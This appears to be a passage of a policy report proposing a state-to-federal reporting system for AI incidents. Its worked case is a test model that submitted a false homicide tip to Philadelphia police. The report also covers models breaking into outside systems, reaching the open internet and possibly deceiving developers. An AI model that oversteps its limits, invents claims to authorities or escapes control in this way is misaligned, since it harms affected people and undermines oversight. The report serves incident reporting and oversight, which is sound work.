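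There is a reasonable case for a single national standard. Frontier models are sold across the country, a developer may have to report the same incident to three states with different deadlines, and federal agencies have expertise that no state can match. But the voluntary practices of October are not a substitute for state law. If a court or Congress removed the states' reporting duties without creating a federal one, companies would again be free to decide what to report.

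### Three bills in Congress

Congress has begun to consider stronger laws, and the leading proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compared three of these proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
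|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for models' unintended actions against others |

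The comparison focuses on testing, approval and liability and does not describe any duty to report incidents. These powers could still change what federal officials learn, because evaluators working inside a company under the SAFE AI Act might notice an escape during a test before the company had decided whether to report it. The regulator could also act on what it learned, which neither the task force nor California's Office of Emergency Services can do on its own authority.

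The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for their agents' unintended attacks. That could give them more reason to prevent such attacks, but also more reason to keep quiet about any that nobody had traced to them. The rule could therefore work against the task force's reported attempt to encourage reporting by limiting liability.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its reporting duty and the federal regulator could become the obvious recipient of the state's reports. The regulator would still need to arrange for states to send them, because leaving state laws in force does not set up reporting to a federal office.

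None of the three has become law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

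## A state-to-federal notification system for AI incidents, worked through

State and federal agencies could agree on a notification system for AI incidents without waiting for Congress. The design below is this report's proposal, and no government has adopted it. It uses the main parts of disease notification and changes them where AI incidents differ. The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 is a good test case because the important dates are public.

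### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

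ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the fullest timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other incidents | 83 |

The police department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though it lasted 81 days, nearly three months. The tip itself did little harm. After Anthropic called, the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Officials have not explained why it was marked as spam, so a future false tip might reach a detective.

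Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that Anthropic also briefed the White House and that police officials met the company's representatives. There is no public sign that any state AI office took part. None had to, because the tip injured nobody and the model did not deceive Anthropic, so the event was not a critical safety incident under California's law. The model was also a Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, and may fall below the law's threshold for computing power.

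A notification system limited to what state law now covers would therefore have done nothing about the tip. The test assumes that California has widened its reporting duty or that Anthropic reports voluntarily.

### The parts of the system

#### A council of state AI offices

California, New York and Illinois would each have one vote on a council of state AI offices, and any state that later passed a reporting law could join. The council would write shared, nonbinding definitions for AI incidents, as the CSTE does for diseases. Two votes out of three would be enough to pass a definition, since the outvoted state would not have to use it. In an emergency the chair could issue a temporary definition, which would lapse after 90 days unless the members approved it.

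Federal agencies and states without a reporting law, such as Pennsylvania, could attend and comment. Developers could also comment on drafts, but they should not vote on which of their own failures count as incidents.

The council would have to decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The 20 visa applications from another Anthropic test could count as one incident, as two (the model filed them in May and August) or as 20. A workable rule would be to count one incident for each combination of cause and affected organisation, and to record the number of actions in a separate field. The visa applications would then be one incident with 20 actions, and the Philadelphia tip would be one incident with one action.

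#### Incident types and deadlines

The list of notifiable incidents should be short enough for a duty officer to remember.

| Incident type | State notifies within | Likely first responder |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or an agent still acting outside its developer's control | 4 hours, by telephone | CISA, the NSA and CAISSI |
| Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon | 4 hours, by telephone | The FBI and weapons specialists |
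| A contained control incident that affected a public body, an essential service or somebody's safety | 24 hours, by telephone | CAISSI, with an agency that knows the affected body |
| A model deceiving its developer or tampering with logs | 24 hours, by telephone | CAISSI |
| Any other control incident | 168 hours, electronically | CAISSI |
| A control near miss | 168 hours, electronically | CAISSI |

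Any incident that met a state's definition of a critical safety incident would go into the 24-hour class or a more urgent one. The hours would run from when the state office received a report or otherwise learned of the incident. After a telephone call, the state would send the written record within 72 hours.

European law also varies its deadlines. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Those deadlines depend on the harm already done, while the CDC's depend more on how soon somebody needs to act. The CDC's approach suits AI incidents better, because an agent that is still out of control needs to be reported faster than a fatal accident that ended last week, even if the agent has hurt nobody.

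#### The minimum record

A first notice would have ten items, all of which Anthropic could probably have filled in on the day it found the tip.

| Item | Entry for the Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Model and version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| When it began | 18 July, 11:27 p.m. (known) |
| When the developer detected it | 28 September (known) |
| Whether it is continuing | Unknown until Anthropic has searched for similar cases |
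| Setting | Internal test with live web access |
| What the model did | Sent police an invented tip about a murder |
| Instructions and limits | No destructive submissions; nothing about forms |
| Who was affected, and whether they know | Philadelphia police; no |
| Evidence kept | Record of the test run; the form's text |

Each date would be labeled "known", "estimated" or "unknown", an approach Sidhu and colleagues describe. The root cause, the number of people harmed and the remedy could wait for a later report. The European Commission's draft template similarly calls for only the likely cause at first.

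California's law requires few of these items. The state office could only ask for the rest, so the council would need either the developers' cooperation or a change in the law to get them.

#### The standing agreement

The states and the federal intake office would agree on terms in advance, in a single data use agreement. Existing CDC agreements provide some of the language. The new agreement would need to cover at least four subjects.

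- **Permitted uses.** Federal agencies could use a notification to contain an incident, warn others at risk, test models and follow trends. They could not use it to award contracts or as evidence in a legal challenge to a state's AI law. Without that last promise, state lawyers might well advise their offices to send nothing.
- **Onward sharing.** An annex would name the agencies that may see notifications, and any other agency would need the state's written consent. In an emergency the intake office could tell anyone able to prevent serious harm, then inform the state within 24 hours. The FTC would stay off the list, because it is investigating AI companies.
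- **Public records.** State laws already exempt the reports from public records requests. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but it might not protect everything in a notification. The intake office would therefore warn the state and the developer before any release, so that they could object. The council would publish yearly totals by incident type.
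- **Enforcement.** The named agencies would not penalise a developer on the strength of a report that it filed on time and in good faith. They could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and a company that hid or falsified important facts would lose the protection. The FBI could use a notification to pursue someone who had stolen or misused a model. States could still fine developers for failing to report.

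No agreement between agencies can bind a court, a private plaintiff or a foreign regulator, so even with these promises, a candid report might come out in a lawsuit. In Illinois the attorney general receives incident reports directly, so developers there would want a matching promise from the state.

Either side could withdraw with 90 days' notice. Unlike the vaccination agreements, this one should keep its restrictions in force after a withdrawal for everything the state had already sent.

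The federal intake office could sit at CAISI, which has staff who test models but no power to punish companies. The office would need someone to answer calls at night, and Congress would have to give it lasting powers and funding.

### How the system would have handled the tip

Suppose California gave developers 72 hours to report, as New York and Illinois will from January. Anthropic found the tip on Monday 28 September, so its report would have reached the Office of Emergency Services by Thursday 1 October.

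The state officer reading the report would first check whether the affected organisation, in this case the police, knew about the incident. They did not, so the officer would telephone them that day. This is the closest equivalent to a county nurse calling a measles patient's contacts, and it requires no technical expertise or federal permission.

Next, the officer would classify the event. Anthropic had the text of the form and the police website had a copy, so the model had undoubtedly sent the tip. It is less clear whether this was a control incident. The model's task was to carry out example tasks on web pages, and nobody had forbidden forms, so the company could argue that the model did what it was told. But an instruction to submit nothing destructive seems to rule out lying to the police about a murder. The sensible class would be "probable", which the officer could revise later. The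 officer would not need to settle the question before calling anyone.

The incident would belong in the 24-hour class because the tip went to a police force and the test run was over. California would call the federal intake office by Friday 2 October and send the record by Sunday.

Federal triage should take no more than another 24 hours. Staff would check whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. In this case, Anthropic's visa applications had raised much the same problem at the State Department, a connection that neither California nor Philadelphia could see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later made the submission of sensitive forms on real websites a separate category. If the State Department's case had also reached the intake office, its staff could have asked other developers to check their tests for the same failure.

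By Saturday 3 October, California would get a reply with the name of the lead agency, any similar cases and the next questions to ask Anthropic. The intake office could then warn other police forces that have online tip forms, much as the CDC alerts doctors to an outbreak. In this case the warning would probably have been more useful than the time saved, because nobody was acting on the Philadelphia tip.

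The time the system saved would depend heavily on the developer's own deadline. The table assumes that Anthropic used all the time allowed and that California telephoned the police on the day it received the report.

| Developer's deadline | Police learn by | Compared with 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California now | 13 October | 6 days later |
| 72 hours | 1 October | 6 days earlier |
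| 24 hours | 29 September | 8 days earlier |

Under California's current deadline, reporting through the state would not have saved time, because Anthropic told the police sooner than it would have had to tell the state. A developer should also contact the affected organisation directly, without waiting for a government office to do it.

### The 72 days before detection

Hoefer counts at least three delays in the Philadelphia episode. A reporting deadline affects only those that start after somebody detects the incident. Even instant reporting would have removed only 9 of the 81 days.

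Developers can miss incidents even when they are looking for them. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests for cases where a model had reached real systems, and found three. According to SecurityWeek, the company overlooked a separate batch of records in that search and came across it in August while preparing material for METR. The batch contained a fourth case, a break-in from January.

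Victims may not notice an incident either. According to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know that a model had broken into their systems. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records from the start, but had no indication that a machine had written it.

Three additions to the system could shorten this part of the delay. First, AI agents could identify themselves to the websites they use, which would make their actions easier to trace, as GovAI aims to do. A label on the form might have let the police recognise the tip in July. A runaway agent might remove the label, but this one had no evident reason to.

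Second, developers could report to the state every three months on how they searched for incidents, how many records they checked and what they found, even if they found nothing. Officials could then distinguish a company that searched and found nothing from one that did not search.

Third, the council could make it easy for outsiders to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but a police officer in Pennsylvania has little reason to know it exists.

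According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This probably does more to prevent another false tip than any notification system could, though it lasts only as long as the company chooses.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection is that there are too few frontier developers to need a state layer. Health departments are useful partly because they collect reports from more doctors and laboratories than a federal office could easily handle. A federal office could contact every frontier developer directly, so passing their reports through state agencies in California or New York adds a step that can fail.

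The states' penalties and the reports they receive from employees and the public are worth keeping, and state laws would survive a change of president. But none of this shows that a developer's report should have to go through a state before federal officials see it.

Removing the company's name would not protect it for long either. Anthropic's report withheld the names of the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police confirmed in a statement the same day that their website had received a false tip from an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police could have named Anthropic even if the company had left its own name out of the report.

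The design therefore gives responders the developer's name but limits how they may use it. Researchers could receive a separate version without names, although they might still guess some of them. Companies would have to trust federal agencies to honor those limits, which is a real drawback, but calling the reports anonymous would not remove it.

Security secrets raise a different problem, because they may belong to the victim. Anthropic gave fewer details in its report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. A state database of such weaknesses would attract hackers, so the minimum record leaves them out. It covers what the model did and who was affected. The developer and the victim keep the technical details until a federal specialist asks for them over a secure channel. This will sometimes slow the specialists down, but a telephone call can still alert them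 to an urgent incident.

#### Expertise and self-reporting

State offices will struggle to investigate frontier models. Anthropic searched 481 million records for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No state AI office could repeat that search. The disease model is only partly reassuring, because local health departments send difficult samples to the CDC's laboratory but investigate most cases themselves.

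In the Philadelphia case, though, the state helped most by noticing that the police did not know and calling them. A state office can also check that a report is complete, ask why it was late and punish a company that hides an incident. For the technical work, it could turn to CAISSI or outside researchers such as METR, which is investigating Anthropic's earlier break-ins. If, after two years, the state offices have only forwarded reports without asking useful questions, the states should drop that step.

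A harder problem is that developers, unlike doctors, report on themselves. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip voluntarily, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter to the company on 2 September that it had not released logs about its earlier incidents and had not fully answered most of the office's questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment.

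The enforcement terms should make it somewhat safer for companies to report honestly, and penalties should make it riskier not to report. Reports from victims, employees and outside testers would catch some of what companies left out, though less dependably than automatic laboratory reports do for disease. An independent auditor with access to the developer's logs and a duty to tell the state about anything reportable would be a closer equivalent to laboratory reporting. Until a check like this exists, the system would miss some of the incidents that companies most wanted to hide, so officials should treat its counts as a minimum.

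### Direct federal reporting and a shared form

One of the two main alternatives to sending reports through the states is direct federal reporting, in which each developer would report to the federal intake office. This would be the fastest route, would avoid three sets of state rules, and is close to what the White House is building. But it would stay voluntary unless Congress acted, and the states would learn about incidents only if a federal official decided to tell them.

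The other option is dual reporting through one shared form. The developer would fill in the ten items once, and the form would go to the state and the federal intake office at the same time. New York already requires something similar of developers that comply through a federal standard. In the Philadelphia case, a shared form with a 72-hour deadline would have reached federal officials by 1 October, a day earlier than notification through California.

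A company's lawyers might write a shared form with the most hostile reader in mind, so neither government would learn much from it. Each office might also assume that the other was calling the police. The form should therefore name one office to contact affected organisations, normally the state's, because it can act without waiting for federal triage.

For developers' own reports, the shared form is the better choice. It keeps the legal force of state law without making federal responders wait for a state official to forward the reports. It would still need the council's definitions, the deadlines and the standing agreement. State-to-federal notification would then cover reports from other sources, such as a warning from an employee, a complaint from a hacked company or a call from a police department about a strange tip.
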